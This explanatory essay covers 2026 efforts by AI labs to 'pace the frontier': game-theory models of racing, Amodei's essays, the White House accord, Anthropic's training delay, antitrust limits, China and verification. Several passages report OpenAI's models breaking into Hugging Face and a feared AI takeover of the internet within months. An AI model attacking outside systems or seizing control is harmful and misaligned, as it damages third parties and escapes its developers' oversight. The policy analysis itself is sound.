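Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, from September 2026, is closer to that idea because it lets firms change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, and pacing means advancing at the same rate as safety research.

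Suppose a firm that races for a year multiplies its own profit by about seven and cuts its rival's to about a third. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far AI is ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on the chance of disaster within a year of racing:

| Speed of safety research | Permanent pacing can't last | Racing or pacing can last | Pacing can last, but constant racing can't |
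|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the firms' top speed | Below 39% | 39% to 63% | Above 63% |
| 90% of the firms' top speed | Below 10% | 10% to 18% | Above 18% |

When the risk is low, a firm can always do better by racing than by pacing permanently, even if its rival races in response. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

The firms in the model agree on the size of the risk, but real firms don't, and one that believed the danger was small would race even if that belief was wrong. Pacing also becomes less attractive when AI is already far ahead of safety research, because the wait for the research to catch up would be longer and more dangerous. The firms may then prefer to keep racing.

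A lab can also speed up in secret, because outsiders see only the models it releases. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing carries a 59% chance of disaster a year. Then pacing can last only if firms release each new model within about seven months of developing it. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the limit is about two months. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats can build a large enough lead before its rival notices to benefit even when the rival starts racing too. The exact times depend on the example's assumptions, including that firms care very little about profits more than a year away. But the general result is that shorter delays make pacing easier to sustain. This supports letting outside evaluators see a lab's unreleased models, which shortens the delay without requiring a release.

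These results seem to conflict with the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities. But in that model each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the others, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models a firm can slow down when it sees its rival do so. Knowing whether a rival has slowed down can therefore help, even if knowing how close it is does harm. An evaluator could confirm that a lab was keeping to an agreed speed without telling its rivals how good its next model was.

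### What the labs did in 2026

In July, employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they asked Washington to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI progress. A copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 people on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among the signatories. By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed. Signing didn't commit anyone to work more slowly, but it let each lab know that senior people at its rivals were also worried.

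On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had argued in January that democracies couldn't slow down because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. According to Puel, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

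Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea of pacing.

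On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord left open the possibility of making the companies' promises law, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026).

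Anthropic announced an actual slowdown on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), it had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said this would give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay didn't follow a security incident and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. More than 100 employees also moved to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

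Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make future models more capable. The effect is probably small. Suppose a lab trains such a model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. If the lab uses the older model for the first 14 days, it loses about 4% of the progress it would otherwise make over the 60 days. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the wait a small first step towards a speed limit.

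In the second essay, Amodei also asks Congress for a law that would require labs to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators in. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. But he still rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

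OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the three words that come next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could then keep its perplexity above the limit while its models became much better at programming or hacking.

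| Date | Step | Who is bound | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nobody | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic, by its own promise to admit evaluators | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, morally but not legally | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Anthropic, by its own choice | At least six weeks once, then 14 days for each frontier model |
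| 30 November | OpenAI's proposal | Nobody until the labs agree | None set yet |
| 4 December | Kaplan's reply | Nobody | None |

### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

There is no clear case yet of an AI company slowing down because a rival did. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a month later. OpenAI was reacting to its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei gave the same attack as a reason, so he may have been responding to the danger rather than to OpenAI's pause.

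Amodei's change of mind between January and September is also evidence that the pace of AI development doesn't depend only on rivalry. In those months, his competitors made no binding promise to slow down, but he came to think AI was more dangerous. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which greater danger can make firms willing to slow down even while they remain rivals.

The labs that supported pacing in September kept releasing better models. Anthropic released its record-breaking Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. It may have done much of the work on the model before September, so the release doesn't prove the promise was empty.

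Anthropic's six-week delay is a chance to see whether its rivals will slow down too. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is equivalent to only about a third of the margin by which Fable 5.2 had beaten the old record. The delay was therefore easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a lab that was behind. By 5 December, neither OpenAI nor Google appeared to have announced a matching delay, but they had had less than a week to do so. If they also delayed their next large training runs, only because Anthropic had, that would be much stronger evidence that rivalry drives the pace than anything their leaders have said.

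### Would an agreement be legal?

AI companies that privately agreed to slow down would risk breaking American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival labs to delay releasing better models could well be one. Companies that break the law can face large fines, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

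Concern for safety may not be a good enough antitrust defence for AI companies that agree to slow down. An American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

Such agreements are legally suspect partly because they can make products more dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's four largest carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would have reduced pollution. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as joint research. They settled the case that year and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

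Each lab can still legally slow down on its own. Labs can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because the courts protect joint requests to the government. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and Congress could create an exemption from competition law. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private deal between labs, but not to public rules like those Amodei wants.

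The legality of a public offer to slow down if others do is harder to judge. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to fix prices, partly through remarks its chairman made on a call with investors. An AI executive who made a specific offer to delay models might face a similar complaint, although safety would be a much better reason than raising rental prices.

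### What if Chinese developers don't slow down?

Suppose the American labs are four months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The American lead would disappear in eight months. A 12-month lead would last two years under the same conditions.

This calculation probably understates how much time American companies have. Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. They also have far fewer chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei's answer is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

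Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this isn't enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to include China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

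The two positions differ mainly on how much time safety research needs. American labs might be able to slow down without China if it needs one year, but not if it needs ten, and the new talks between the American and Chinese governments don't yet cover the pace of AI development.

### Could the labs check on one another?

Large training runs are hard to hide completely, since they need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a busy data centre is training a better model or serving customers. A lab could also delay its largest training run as promised, but use the same computing power to improve an existing model.

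Evaluators with the same access as an employee could see the difference and check whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a lab that admits them voluntarily can end the arrangement. A rival would have more reason to trust the evaluators if the law required every lab to admit them, as Amodei now proposes.

The disagreement about perplexity is part of the same problem, because labs can only check a limit on models' ability if they agree on how to measure it. A firm that distrusts its rivals will worry about any measure they could game. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but they would become looser over time as researchers found ways to get better models from the same amount of it.

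### Are labs already free to slow down?

David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, argues that labs that want to slow down are already free to do so. He is right, and Anthropic's delay is an example. It is also fair to ask why people who describe such serious dangers continue to build the technology.

In the assurance game, a firm could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to stop alone. In the example with a hazard rate of 1, a firm that stops while its rival races gets 0.7 instead of 1.2, and the danger from the rival remains. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

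But if labs trust each other enough and can quickly see what the others are doing, the models imply that one of them should be willing to slow down first. A lab can also take steps that put it at little disadvantage, such as letting evaluators in, without waiting for its rivals. A lab that did none of these things would give Sacks good reason to doubt that it wanted to slow down at all.

### Do the leaders want protection from competitors?

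In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to go public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

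Economic theory gives some support to this suspicion. In the raffle model of a race, if all firms spend less, each can expect higher profits, so they would like to slow down together even if their technology were perfectly safe. A slowdown could also preserve the firms' current ranking, which would benefit the leader.

Safety rules can also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits and evaluators, the bill would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, but 20% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $100 million. A law could reduce this problem by applying only to developers of the most capable models, though it would have to define the frontier clearly.

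Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge of self-interest so well. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing any weakening of AI companies' liability for the harm they cause, and arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Both could be expensive for Anthropic. The training delay also slows Anthropic while its rivals remain free to continue.

A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs, so its motive for supporting the rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good. That motive does matter in deciding who should write the rule. A lab that mainly wanted protection from competition would prefer rules that kept newcomers out but let it continue at its own speed. A lab mainly concerned about danger should accept limits that apply to the leading lab first and let outsiders decide when that lab may go further.
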